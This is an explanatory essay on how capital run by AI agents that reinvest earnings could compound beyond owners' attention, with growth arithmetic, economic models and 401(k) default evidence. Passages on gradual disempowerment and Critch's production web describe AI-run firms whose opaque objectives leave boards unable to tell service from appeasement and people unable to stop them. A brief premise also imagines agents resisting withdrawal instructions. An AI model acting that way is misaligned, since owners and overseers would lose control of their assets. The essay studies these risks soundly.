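# Automatic reinvestment and compounding of capital managed by AI agents

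## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Some agents can hold money and reinvest what they earn on it without anyone deciding whether to spend the earnings. Economists, AI researchers and a blogger have supplied parts of an argument that capital managed this way could grow too large for its owners to keep track of, until a large part of the economy no longer responds to what people want to buy.

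Suppose a woman put $500,000 into a fund nine years ago and gave an AI agent the power to run it. Her only instruction was to reinvest all income, and she has not checked the account since the second year. The fund has earned 8% every year and now holds just under $1 million. This year it will earn about $80,000, which the agent will use to buy more assets.

Her fund is agent-managed capital, meaning money or assets that an AI system can invest or spend without approval of each transaction, whoever legally owns them. An agent's treasury is the pool of assets in the accounts or wallets that it or its project controls. She is the owner, the person legally entitled to the capital and its earnings. Her original $500,000 is contributed capital, which owners or outside investors put in. The other $500,000 is retained earnings, the running total of past earnings, minus losses, that the fund has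 not paid out to her. She left a standing instruction, a rule that is set once and applies until someone changes it.

If the agent sent $20,000 of this year's $80,000 in earnings to her, or to a school she named, that would be a distribution. The retention ratio, the share of a period's earnings that the agent does not distribute, would drop from 100% to 75%. Retention is broader than reinvestment, which means using earnings to acquire assets or capacity that should produce further earnings. An agent that held the $80,000 in cash would retain it without reinvesting it. A distribution does not always lead to spending, since she might move the $20,000 to a savings account at another bank. She makes a consumption decision, a human choice to spend earnings instead of investing them, only if she buys something with the money.

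The fund separates ownership, control and benefit. She legally owns the money, and the agent controls it from day to day. Nobody has benefited by consuming anything bought with the fund's earnings, though she may still value the security of having the money. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites the sociologist Max Weber for the point that people keep capital in firms for reasons beyond the wish to consume. Nine years without a distribution could therefore be neglect or exactly what she wants. The answer depends on her attention, meaning the time she spends and the deliberate choices she makes about what happens to the capital and its earnings.

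Her neighbour started with the same sum and earns the same 8%, but he takes out half the earnings every year. He has withdrawn about $212,000 to spend, and his fund holds about $712,000. Her fund now makes up 58% of their combined capital, up from half. Market selection is this process across a whole economy, in which some investors' share of total wealth grows while others' shrinks because of how they save and invest.

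### The premises and the two conclusions

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that manages capital reinvests the earnings unless someone tells it otherwise.
2. Retained earnings compound, because each year's earnings enlarge the sum that earns in the next.
3. Owners have limited attention, and it does not grow along with their capital.
4. Agents that accumulate gain share at the expense of those that pay out.
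5. Therefore no human spending choice steers a growing part of the economy.

The woman made a choice nine years ago, and her agent is still carrying it out. The conclusion is only that she has made no new decision about the money since then, although the sum has doubled.

It can also be read in a weak or a strong sense. The weak claim is that nobody is looking. The woman could log in tomorrow, cancel the instruction and withdraw her million, but she has not. The strong claim is that owners could no longer redirect the money even if they looked. If the woman ordered a withdrawal, the money would not come, or withdrawing it would cause losses that no owner would accept. All four premises could be true and still support only the weak claim, because neither compounding nor neglect removes her ability to withdraw the money. The strong claim needs a further cause, such as an agent that resists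 instructions, a contract that locks the capital in, or businesses so dependent on one another that withdrawing money would ruin the owner.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that the economy serves people as well as it does because it depends on them as both consumers and workers. Firms have to make things that people will buy, and they have to pay people to make them. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. In this account, everyday shopping and work matter more than boycotts and strikes.

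If AI replaces human labour, households lose their wages and, with them, the spending that lets them influence what is produced. Firms also hand over decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers to AI. Close human oversight slows these decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on it to be outcompeted. They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and may even grow richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks while growth figures look healthy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

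Kulveit and colleagues' chapter on the economy does not explain how AI-run capital would grow so large. It describes AI systems commanding a growing share of resources and investors preferring firms that scale without people, but it does not derive that share from retained earnings that compound. The competitive pressure it describes also falls on firms that keep people in the loop, not on firms that pay dividends. A company could remove every human from its operations and still distribute its whole profit to shareholders, who would spend it. The argument about reinvestment requires competition to favour retaining profits as well as speed, and other writers have to supply that part.

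### Who supplies the missing steps

The reinvestment step appears most explicitly in work on taxation by two economists. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, imagine a late stage of automation in which a few people own the AI industry and are close to "consumption-saturated": they already buy nearly everything they want. Most of the returns then go back into the industry, and AI systems increasingly decide where. To work out how a state could tax such an economy, they model a single AI entity that owns all the capital, K. Gross output is AK, where A measures productivity and includes the capital that survives from one period to the next. The entity spends dK on goals of its own, which do nothing for any human in the model, and the government taxes the remainder at a rate τ:

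K(next period) = (1 − τ) × (A − d) × K

If the entity has logarithmic preferences and a discount factor γ (how much it values next period relative to this one), its best choice is d = (1 − γ)A. With γ at 0.96, it spends 4% of gross output and reinvests the other 96%, before tax. Gross output includes the old capital, so that 4% is a larger share of the period's earnings, 54% at a return of 8% and 12% at a return of about 50%. The claim that nearly all earnings are reinvested therefore depends on very high returns or a very patient entity.

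People in this model consume only tax revenue, so the tax serves the same purpose as a distribution from the woman's fund. The best tax rate for them is 1 minus their own discount factor, or around 4%.

The model assumes that AI systems will own capital, so none of this is evidence that they will. Korinek and Lockwood offer three readings of that assumption, with very different implications for control. In the first, the owners are humans whose consumption is saturated. They could still redirect the money, so this reading supports the weak claim. In the second, AI systems accumulate resources as a means to their own ends, which supports the strong claim. In the third, a government or non-profit runs the system for human welfare, and the system likewise reinvests everything beyond a small constant fraction of its resources. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a shorter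 account for general readers, describes AI systems that run companies "while reinvesting most surplus" and calls the scenario hypothetical.

The woman's agent reinvests by default because she told it to. Some papers suggest that agents have a deeper tendency to accumulate resources. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that any agent with a goal will find it useful to control resources, so an agent running a vending machine needs the stock it has and will want more. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports simulations in which agents produced, acquired and exchanged resources without explicit economic instructions. However, the simulated agents needed energy to keep operating, so the environment nearly guaranteed this result, and stocking up on energy is very different from withholding money from an owner. The premise doesn't require such a tendency, since a default setting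 that nobody changes has the same effect on the balance.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, make the claim closest to the argument's step about shares. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty's observation that the capital of the rich tends to grow faster than that of the poor, partly because the rich save more but more importantly because large fortunes earn higher returns. Under full automation, they expect the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up controlling almost everything. Their forecast concerns which people gain share, and it leaves open whether people still direct the money. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, notes that returns in the past fell as societies accumulated capital, fast enough to stop capital's share of income from exploding. He finds it plausible that robots able to replace workers would weaken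 this effect. If returns still fall fast enough as capital accumulates, the woman's 8% return will not last.

The evidence on attention is mostly prediction. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think that agents able to carry out complex, long-running tasks with little direct human oversight may spread across the economy in the coming decade. *How to Count AIs* goes further, predicting that full human control over agents' behaviour will become impracticable. We can't infer from either prediction how often the owner of an agent-run fund checks it. Nor can we infer this from saturation, which is central for Korinek and Lockwood, because a billionaire with nothing left to buy may still watch every trade.

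One objection to the conclusion is that an economy in which nobody spends has no customers. Korinek's conference slides *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) reject as a fallacy the idea that humans are necessary to provide demand, and a companion set, *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018), claims to demonstrate that a "machine-only" economy is feasible. Firms would buy from one another in order to expand. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, demand would shrink to firms' own investment demand. Even if such an economy is feasible, another recent model, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), suggests that its growth might not last. In that model, the resources that agents absorb are a leak that competes with both human consumption and reinvestment. The economy appears to boom until fragile systems fail together and capital shrinks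 abruptly. On this account, much of what agents absorb never compounds. The same paper describes a stable regime in which agents produce enough to cover their own costs and a large rise in human consumption.

### Two scenarios: the ascended economy and the production web

Kulveit and colleagues note that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", citing Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016). Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars and automates the roles of the inventor, the workers and the chief executive one at a time. Then an algorithm-run venture fund becomes the owner, and other automated companies become the customers. He imagines a programmer connecting a successful machine investor to a DAO, which he describes as a leaderless investment fund that allocates money by its members' votes. People would send in money and get more back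 a couple of years later.

That last detail matters because in Alexander's own example the distributions still arrive. He then argues against his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sell to companies that sell to people, and however many layers of funds own one another, humans should remain the "stockholders of last resort". He thinks humans would drop out only by accident. A steel-mining company and a mining-robot company might trade steel for robots forever with no outside buyer, or each of a hundred layers of ownership might slightly distort the wishes of the layer below. He also considers a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity for mathematics, and suggests that such an entity would matter only in proportion to its money, say 0.1% of the total. However, that share would rise every year if the charity kept all its earnings while people consumed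 part of theirs, and returns were equal. Alexander does not expect an ascended economy anyway, because he thinks superintelligence would arrive and upset everything first.

Andrew Critch, a researcher who credits Alexander with the term, follows the idea to its bleakest outcome in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that makes management decisions, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls a "production web" that needs no outside input. Goods are cheap and plentiful. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports until countries with looser rules pull ahead. Critch varies these details to show that competitive pressure leads to the same outcome whoever automates first.

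Partway through, the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. This is already worse than the weak claim, because the boards are examining the firms and still cannot understand them. By the end nobody can stop the companies, and the strong claim holds in full. Yet a management system that served its shareholders faithfully could automate everything, trade at top speed and still pay them whenever they asked. People lose control in Critch's stories because the firms' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned for productive business practices, and because people have come to depend on what the firms make. Accumulation raises the stakes but does not cause the loss of control.

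### What evidence each premise would need

Compounding is true as arithmetic, so the open questions are what agents earn after costs and losses, and whether that rate holds as the capital grows. Testing the claim about attention would require records of how often owners review an account or change an instruction, and whether they do so less as the sum rises. To support the claim about selection, a study would have to find that those who retain more of their earnings gain share, and separate that effect from the advantage of being faster, better informed or luckier.

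Establishing whether agents reinvest by default would require accounts that separate earnings from contributed capital and record payments to owners and what the agent bought with the rest. Accounts alone cannot establish the strong claim. Companies, trusts and foundations that have kept their earnings for decades can show whether long retention weakens the control of the people entitled to the money. For agents that hold money now, the key evidence would be a case in which an owner tried to take it back and could not.

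## Calculating how fast capital grows when its earnings are kept

A pool of capital grows each year by its retention ratio multiplied by its return. Suppose a pool holds W and earns a return r, so that its earnings for the year are rW. If the agent keeps a share b of those earnings and pays out the rest, next year's pool is

W × (1 + b × r)

and after t years it is W × (1 + b × r)^t. The woman's fund therefore doubles in nine years, while her neighbour's, which keeps only half its earnings, grows at 4% and takes nearly 18.

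The formula leaves out new money from owners. It also assumes that the agent reinvests the earnings it keeps and gets the same return on them. If the agent holds them as cash instead, the pool's growth rate falls every year.

### How long a small pool takes to catch a large one

Imagine that two pools hold all the capital in an economy. Pool A has 1% of it and keeps all its earnings. Pool B has the other 99% and pays out half. Both earn 8%, so A grows by 8% a year, B grows by 4%, and A gains on B by a factor of 1.08/1.04, or about 3.8% a year. B starts out 99 times as large, so A draws level when

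(1.08/1.04)^t = 99, or t = ln 99 / ln(1.08/1.04) ≈ 122 years.

After 50 years, A still has only about 6% of the total. A's share takes 122 years to grow from half to 99%.

If A earns 20% instead of 8%, it catches up with B in about 32 years. The rate of return matters more here than how much of its earnings A keeps. If A earned 20% and paid out half, it would catch B in 82 years, 40 years sooner than if it earned 8% and kept everything. An agent that invests unusually well can therefore pay its owner generously and still increase its share of capital, while an ordinary investor that never pays out increases its share very slowly.

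The example also assumes that B's owners keep withdrawing money. If they stopped, both pools would grow at 8% and A's share would stay at 1%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a whole economy of savers who react to one another. Households expect AI to take over human work, and they expect control of the AI labour to go to whoever is rich when that happens. Each household saves more to become richer relative to the others, but because they all do it, their relative wealth doesn't change. They consume less, and the extra capital lowers what capital earns in production. Interest rates still rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition, because savers also value wealth as a claim on future AI labour.

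### What fees, taxes and bad years take away

If the agent costs a share f of the pool each year, and the government taxes the remaining earnings at a rate τ, growth becomes

b × (1 − τ) × (r − f).

With a 1% fee and a 25% tax, the woman's fund grows at 5.25% a year instead of 8%. Fees and taxes that apply equally to both pools also slow A's progress against B, since they shrink the gap between the two growth rates. Many countries tax a gain only when the investor sells the asset, so an agent that never sells can put off the tax for decades, which favours retention.

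Some costs don't grow with the size of the fund. An agent that costs $2,000 a year to run takes 0.4% of a $500,000 fund but 10% of a $20,000 fund, which is more than the smaller fund earns. Trammell and Patel point out that if the cost of good investment advice rises more slowly than the sum invested, large funds will earn higher returns than small ones even when everyone can buy the same advice.

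They also suggest that governments could limit retention directly by requiring individuals to spend a minimum share of their assets each year, much as American foundations generally have to spend at least 5%. A pool that earns 8% and spends 5% of its assets grows by 3%, so under this rule A would never catch B. But Trammell and Patel think returns in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5%, and the minimum would then hardly matter unless governments raised it. High returns would also make capital harder to tax. If an investor has equal sums in two countries and one raises its tax, she might send all new investment to the other. The low-tax country would then hold twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

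Volatility lowers the compound growth rate. If a pool of $100 gains 50% one year and loses 40% the next, it grows to $150 and then falls to $90. The average return is 5%, but the pool has shrunk by about 5.1% a year. A standard approximation for the compound growth rate is the average return minus half the variance. Here each return is 45 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.45² = 0.2025, and the approximation gives 5% − 10.1% = −5.1%.

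An agent that reinvests everything can reduce this cost by risking less of the pool. Suppose the 50% gain and the 40% loss are equally likely each year. An agent that stakes a quarter of the pool and holds the rest in cash gains 12.5% in a good year and loses 10% in a bad one, so one of each leaves it 1.25% ahead. A quarter is the best stake under the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel expect investors who roughly follow this rule to end up with nearly everything, provided that everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities. Whether markets select for such investors in practice is a separate question.

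The table applies these adjustments to the two pools. Unless a row says otherwise, both earn 8%, A keeps everything and B keeps half.

| Case | A grows by | B grows by | Years until A draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No costs | 8% | 4% | 122 |
| Both pay a 1% fee | 7% | 3.5% | 138 |
| Both pay a 25% tax on earnings | 6% | 3% | 160 |
| Both pay the fee and the tax | 5.25% | 2.6% | 182 |
| A earns 20% | 20% | 4% | 32 |
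| A earns 20% but pays out half | 10% | 4% | 82 |
| A alternates between +60% and −20%, averaging 20% | 13.1% | 4% | 55 |
| A must spend 5% of its assets a year | 3% | 4% | never |

### Whether returns hold as capital piles up

So far the return has not depended on how much capital exists. That is reasonable for a fund of $1 million, but not for one that holds half the economy. The standard way to study the problem is the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Output Y comes from capital K and labour L:

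Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

The exponent 1/3 is capital's share of income. It means that 10% more capital, with the same number of workers, produces only about 3% more output. Each year, people save and invest a share s of output Y, and a share δ of the capital K wears out. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht compares this to a leaky bucket that leaks more as it fills, until the water coming in only replaces what runs out. Capital stops growing once investment equals the capital that wears out, or sY = δK.

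Suppose the population and technology stay the same, and people raise their saving from 25% of output to 100%. In the new steady state, the ratio of capital to output must be four times as high. Since output is proportional to the cube root of capital, this requires eight times as much capital, which produces twice as much output. With 5% depreciation, output grows by 5% a year at first and by only 1% a year after about two decades, and growth ends once output has doubled.

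In this model, an economy full of agents that retain all their earnings would drive the net return on capital below zero. Before the change, a unit of capital adds 6.7% of its value to output each year, or 1.7% after depreciation of 5%. At the end it adds 1.7% before depreciation, so the net return is minus 3.3%. Savers who want 3–5% a year after depreciation, the range Albrecht uses, would have stopped accumulating long before then.

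In an AK model, output is simply proportional to capital: Y = AK. Twice as much capital produces twice as much, however much there already is, and growth is

s × A − δ.

With A = 0.15 and 5% depreciation, the economy grows 1% a year if it saves 40% of output and 10% a year if it saves all of it. Both rates last forever. The formula for a single pool now applies to the whole economy. Each $100 of capital produces $15 a year, of which $5 replaces worn-out machines and $10 is earnings. Saving 40% of output means investing $6, which covers the $5 of replacement and leaves $1 of the earnings to add to capital. The retention ratio is therefore 10%, and multiplying it by the 10% return gives 1% growth.

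### How AI could move an economy from Solow towards AK

Returns fall in the Solow model because the number of workers is fixed. Trammell and Patel use the example of hammers, which lose value once there are more hammers than hands to hold them. If a robot can do everything a worker can, investment produces hands as well as hammers. Doubling the capital doubles both, so output doubles too.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that growth depends on which inputs can accumulate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that for most of the past 10,000 years higher output led to larger populations, more capital and better technology, which sped up growth. The link between output and population broke in the late 19th century, when richer families began to have fewer children. Robots would restore it in another form, because an economy could again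 turn output into labour.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to make more machines would sharply raise growth and lower labour's share of income, even if people still did the research. Automating research without automating production may not have the same effects.

Current evidence points to the Solow case. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They claim that AI will change this. Albrecht objects that this change alone would not produce an AK economy. If capital and labour become easier to swap but returns still fall far enough, capital's share of income might rise to 70% or 80% and accumulation would then stop. Growth continues forever only if s × A is greater than δ, where A is now the level towards which the productivity of extra capital falls.

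Fast technical progress raises that hurdle. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, and Trammell and Patel cite the same rate for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. With A = 0.15 and depreciation of 30%, capital shrinks even if people save everything. But this comparison is too harsh, because much of the 30% is obsolescence. A chip that loses value because a better one has come out still does as much work as before, so its owner earns less but the economy can produce just as much.

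Land and other natural resources could also stop growth. According to Trammell and Patel, they receive around 5% of income worldwide. If that share stayed fixed and capital took the other 95%, quadrupling the saving rate would raise output by a factor of 4^19, about 275 billion, before growth ended. Resources would then barely limit growth, but a fixed share assumes that producers can always substitute other inputs for a scarce resource. If some use of land or energy has no substitute, the resource's price and share of income will rise, and returns on everything else will fall much sooner. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to approach 100% eventually, once solar panels and robot factories fill the planet.

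Energy would become a problem earlier. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that building four times today's capital stock with today's methods would use up most of the world's remaining oil. It also finds that an economy running on solar power with storage, or on nuclear power, would grow more slowly than one running on fossil fuels, but still fast. Mining is a smaller obstacle. Extracting copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings of the economy, which would lengthen a doubling time of about ten and a half months by only about a week.

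Regulation could slow growth or prevent it. Delays matter more when growth is fast: if capital could double in ten months, an owner whose money is all tied up in a delayed factory for two years misses more than two doublings. Governments could also limit the number of robots, the use of land or the power supply. In the podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation, and argues that competition makes restraint unstable. Growth models can't predict whether states would hold back while their rivals grew, because that depends on politics.

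### Who would buy the output

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* asked who would be buying a car every other day if the economy doubled every month. This is the objection about customers that Korinek called a fallacy, and a model the mathematician John von Neumann presented in the 1930s shows why. In his model, every good is made from other goods, and all the surplus goes into making more of them. Workers are treated only as another input, one that uses up food.

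The two companies in Alexander's blog post that trade steel for robots can serve as a small version. Suppose that:

- making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel and 0.4 of a robot;
- making a robot uses up 0.9 tonnes of steel and 0.2 of a robot.

The companies start the year with 120 tonnes of steel and 80 robots. They use all of it and end the year with 150 tonnes and 100 robots, which is 25% more of each. They can repeat this every year without selling anything to a household.

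If a robot sells for 1.5 times the price of a tonne of steel, each company's inputs cost 80% of what its output sells for, so each earns 25% on its spending. This return equals the growth rate, as in von Neumann's model. If people took a tenth of the output for themselves each year, growth would fall to 12.5%. If they took a fifth, the economy would only replace what it used up.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applies the same idea to American industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* uses government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on their equipment and how fast it wears out. It assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that no other technology improves. A robot that costs $30,000 to make would pay for itself in about six weeks. If factories ran as hard as they would in a national emergency and reinvested everything,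 the economy would double in under 11 months. At today's working hours, and with robots and computing ten times as expensive, doubling would take just over two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* allows for cheaper, short-lived equipment and for older production methods that use more labour, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

Part 1 finds doubling times of around two years even with moderate saving rates, so people would not have to stop consuming. The figures assume full automation and describe an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. A commenter on Moorhouse's episode objected that Binder had shown such growth to be possible but not how likely it was.

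Growth in the number of machines also differs from a return that an investor could spend. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell imagined that one robot might become 100 within a year. If the price of a robot, measured in things people consume, fell by 99% over the same year, the owner would be no richer. Albrecht similarly argues that consumers may pay less and less for the trillionth semiconductor. Binder's growth rates are therefore not forecasts of what an agent-managed fund would earn.

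Von Neumann's model doesn't explain why anyone would want an economy like this. In 1961 the economist Edmund Phelps proposed a standard for judging it, the golden rule, which is the saving rate that gives people the highest level of consumption they can sustain. In the Solow model that rate equals capital's share of income, which is one third here. If people save more than that, they consume less both now and later, because maintaining the extra machines uses up all the extra output.

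At the golden rule, the return on capital, r, equals the growth rate. Capital grows at b × r, where b is the retention ratio, so if workers save nothing, b must be 100%. Owners then reinvest all their earnings and workers spend all their wages. This can be ideal for consumers even though capital never pays out, as long as two thirds of income goes to workers who spend it. In an AK economy without wages, the same retention ratio leaves people with nothing to consume. The result therefore depends on people having some other income, which AI that replaces labour would take away.

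The objection about buyers is stronger as a claim about motives. The reader who asked about the cars said he meant an economy that humans still controlled, and he doubted that its owners would want such growth. Others answered that rivals might pursue an arms race, or that someone might want to remake the world to fit an ideology. In the same interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas said that for automation to shrink the economy through a lack of demand, the rich would have to want nothing more and also stop investing the money they didn't spend. He thinks this combination very unlikely. It is especially unlikely when an agent has a standing instruction to reinvest, because the agent will keep ordering machines whether or not its owner wants anything, though it is less certain that those machines will earn a return.

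### The debate over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

Trammell and Patel's essay, published at the end of December 2025, extends the two-pool example to everyone. If, after full automation, all people paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, inequality would settle at a high level. They put the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it, at perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some people also save more or earn higher returns, their share keeps growing, and falling returns no longer slow them down.

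Albrecht, replying to the last part, doubts that returns would stay high forever. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts the arithmetic but disputes its unstated assumptions. He thinks the conclusion holds only if humans keep owning most of the capital, can still invest sensibly when AI systems far outthink them, and live under governments that respect property claims of any size. He thinks the best returns would go to AI systems instructed to seek them, and he expects those systems to end up with all the capital if the law lets them own it. He also endorses a response from Kulveit, who expects the human share of capital to fall to zero and humans to then lose control of the state.

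The woman owns whatever her agent earns, however high the return. Zvi's conclusion therefore depends on either a legal change that lets AI systems own property or a breakdown of the laws that protect her property, and he argues that both are likely. His objection makes *Capital in the 22nd Century* a poor guide to which humans will be rich, but it doesn't weaken the case that agent-managed capital would grow. It also strengthens the worry that owners might lose control of that capital.

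Imas disagrees about what wealthy people want. In the 2026 interview, Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay him dividends but prefers to have it build data centres. Trammell thought that people with no limit to what they want would save more and end up with most of the wealth. Imas answered that the rich will spend more if returns fall, and that people who build fortunes have usually gone on to spend them, often on things like libraries. He conceded that he had no answer if a handful of exceptions is enough to produce the outcome Trammell described. Trammell added that such exceptions existed in the past too, but that heirs and foundations spent the fortunes before the fortunes could grow to dominate the economy. An agent with a standing instruction to reinvest might be such an exception even when its owner is not, because the instruction doesn't weaken as the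 fund grows.

### What happens when everyone has a good agent

Pool A caught B in 32 years because it earned 20% while B earned 8%. That advantage is hard to keep as A grows. Suppose capital as a whole earns 8%. While A has 1% of it, A can earn 20% and everyone else still earns 7.9%. Once A has 40%, a 20% return would give A everything that capital as a whole earns, and everyone else would earn nothing. A's return has to fall before that point, unless A is creating new wealth that raises the average.

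Competition would probably erode the advantage sooner. If other investors have equally capable agents, those agents will also find any underpriced asset that A's agent finds, and their bids will raise its price until it earns no more than other assets. Trammell and Patel expect that once AI systems do the investing, everyone with the same budget for advice will get equally good advice. They acknowledge that some firms may start with private knowledge built up over years, but expect it to lose its value as the world changes.

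A temporary advantage gives the pool a one-time boost. If A's extra 12 percentage points halve every five years, A ends up about 2.3 times as large as it would have been without them. It then catches up with B after about 100 years.

Large investors may keep some advantage even if all agents are equally clever. Very fast-growing young firms are often private, and only founders, early employees and large investors can buy into them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. In the later interview with Patel, however, Trammell guessed that AI would make going public cheaper and that buying a slice of the whole economy would keep getting easier. If he is right, small funds should earn nearly the same rate of return as large ones.

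Pools could still grow at different rates if their returns were equal. If no agent could beat the others, they would differ only in how much risk they take, what they cost to run and how much they pay out. Pool A could not earn 20%, but it would still gain 3.8% a year on B as long as B's owners withdrew half of their earnings and A's owner withdrew nothing.

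## Checking whether owners' attention falls behind the capital

The argument's third premise is that owners' attention does not grow with their capital. The simplest measure for testing this is money per hour of review. Suppose an owner puts $100,000 into an agent-run fund that earns 8% a year and reinvests everything, and spends ten hours a year reviewing it. Each hour covers $10,000 at the start. After 30 years the fund holds about $1.006 million, and if the owner still spends ten hours a year on it, each hour covers about $100,600.

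To keep the ratio at $10,000 of capital per hour, he would need about 100 hours a year by then, and over 1,000 hours a year after another 30 years, half of a full-time job. If his hours stay fixed, the capital per hour rises for as long as the fund grows. Part of the increase is inflation, though. If prices rise by 3% a year, his fund after 30 years is worth about $415,000 in first-year dollars, or $41,500 per hour.

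He could also pay people to read the accounts for him. At $100 an hour, one hour of review a year for every $10,000 in the fund would cost 1% of the fund annually, however large it gets. The reviewers could tell him whether the agent had followed its instructions, but he would still have to decide for himself whether he would now rather spend the money.

### Why money per hour may mean nothing

Dividing capital by the hours an owner spends overseeing it can be a misleading measure of neglect, because one instruction can govern any sum. "Put everything in an index fund and reinvest the dividends" takes as long to check for $1 million as for $100,000. By this measure, a pensioner with the larger fund looks ten times as negligent as one with the smaller, although both made the same decision and may be equally happy with it.

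The man's workload depends more on how many decisions the agent has made since he last looked. Suppose his $1 million is in one index fund and the agent reinvests the dividends every quarter. Ten hours a year gives him two and a half hours for each of the four decisions. If the agent makes 3,000 decisions a year with the same $1 million, he has twelve seconds for each.

Even 3,000 decisions are manageable if they are all alike, because he can check a sample. If he draws 60 at random and finds that every one followed his instructions, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 3,000 broke them. At ten minutes each, the 60 checks take all of his ten hours. A sample of 60 would also be enough for 300,000 decisions.

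Sampling works badly when the decisions vary. If the agent makes 20 kinds of decision, such as making loans, signing leases and buying private companies, the owner may need as many as 1,200 checks, taking 200 hours, to have the same confidence about each kind. A sample also tends to miss rare decisions. If one of the 3,000 decisions is to pledge the whole fund as security for a loan, 60 random checks have a 2% chance of finding it. The owner would do better to require his approval for anything that limits later withdrawals.

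A larger fund lets the agent buy more kinds of things, but the agent doesn't have to buy them. Owners' attention therefore falls behind when the agent's activities multiply, and growth in the balance is at best a rough sign that they have.

Checking the agent's work also does not show whether the owner would still choose the same instruction. If a man told his agent at 35 to reinvest everything so that he could retire early, that instruction may no longer suit him at 65, even if the agent has never made a mistake.

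### What savers do with a default

The best evidence on whether people endorse the instructions that apply to them comes from the 401(k), an American retirement account funded from an employee's wages. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large health and insurance company that changed its enrolment rules on 1 April 1998. Before then, employees had to sign up and choose a contribution and a fund. People hired afterwards were enrolled automatically unless they opted out, with 3% of their pay going into a money market fund (a low-risk fund of short-term debt). They could change the contribution or the fund at any time.

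After 3 to 15 months in the job, 86% of the automatically enrolled employees were in the plan, compared with 37% at the same point among people hired in the year before the change. The company had also dropped its one-year waiting period for joining, but Madrian and Shea found that this made almost no difference.

Employees kept the default settings as readily as they stayed enrolled. Sixty-one percent of all employees hired under the new rules kept both the 3% contribution and the money market fund, a combination only 1% of earlier hires had chosen. Some of the 61% would not otherwise have saved. But Madrian and Shea calculate that even if every saver added by automatic enrolment had stayed at 3%, about 53% of the new employees would have been contributing at that rate. The actual figure was 65%, so roughly 12% of the new employees would probably have joined anyway and chosen a different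 rate.

Any standing instruction could be tested with a comparison like the one between 61% and 1%, by counting how many people keep it when it is the default and how many choose it when they have to choose something. Madrian and Shea think many employees took the company's settings as advice, so keeping a default isn't always neglect. Higher earners, who had more at stake, were also more likely to change the default. Among employees earning under $20,000, 74% kept it, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000.

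The woman whose fund has doubled in nine years wrote her own instruction, so she wanted it at least once. If a company sold agents with "reinvest all income" switched on by default, its customers would be in the same position as the employees, and most of them might never have decided to reinvest.

### How often owners look, and when

Savers rarely change their investments, even when doing so is free. *Portfolio Choice, Trading, and Returns in a Large 401(k) Plan* (Agnew, Balduzzi and Sundén, 2000) followed 6,778 accounts at one firm from April 1994 to August 1998. Participants could move their money every day without charge, but they did so only once every 3.85 years on average, and in more than 87% of the yearly records they made no change. *The Inattentive Participant* (Mitchell, Mottola and colleagues, 2006) found much the same among 1.2 million workers in over 1,500 plans. Over two years,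 80% made no trades and another 11% made only one.

Rare decisions can redirect a lot of money. In the accounts that Agnew and colleagues studied, the average share that savers allocated to stocks rose from 28% in 1994 to 56% in 1998, although the average saver made only about one change in that time. Some of the increase may have come from people who joined later. Agnew and colleagues point out that trading this rarely is consistent with sensible investing if each change takes some effort. Customers of a discount brokerage in an earlier study traded more than five times as often. Someone who seeks out an AI agent to manage her money may be more like those customers than like an employee whose firm enrolled her.

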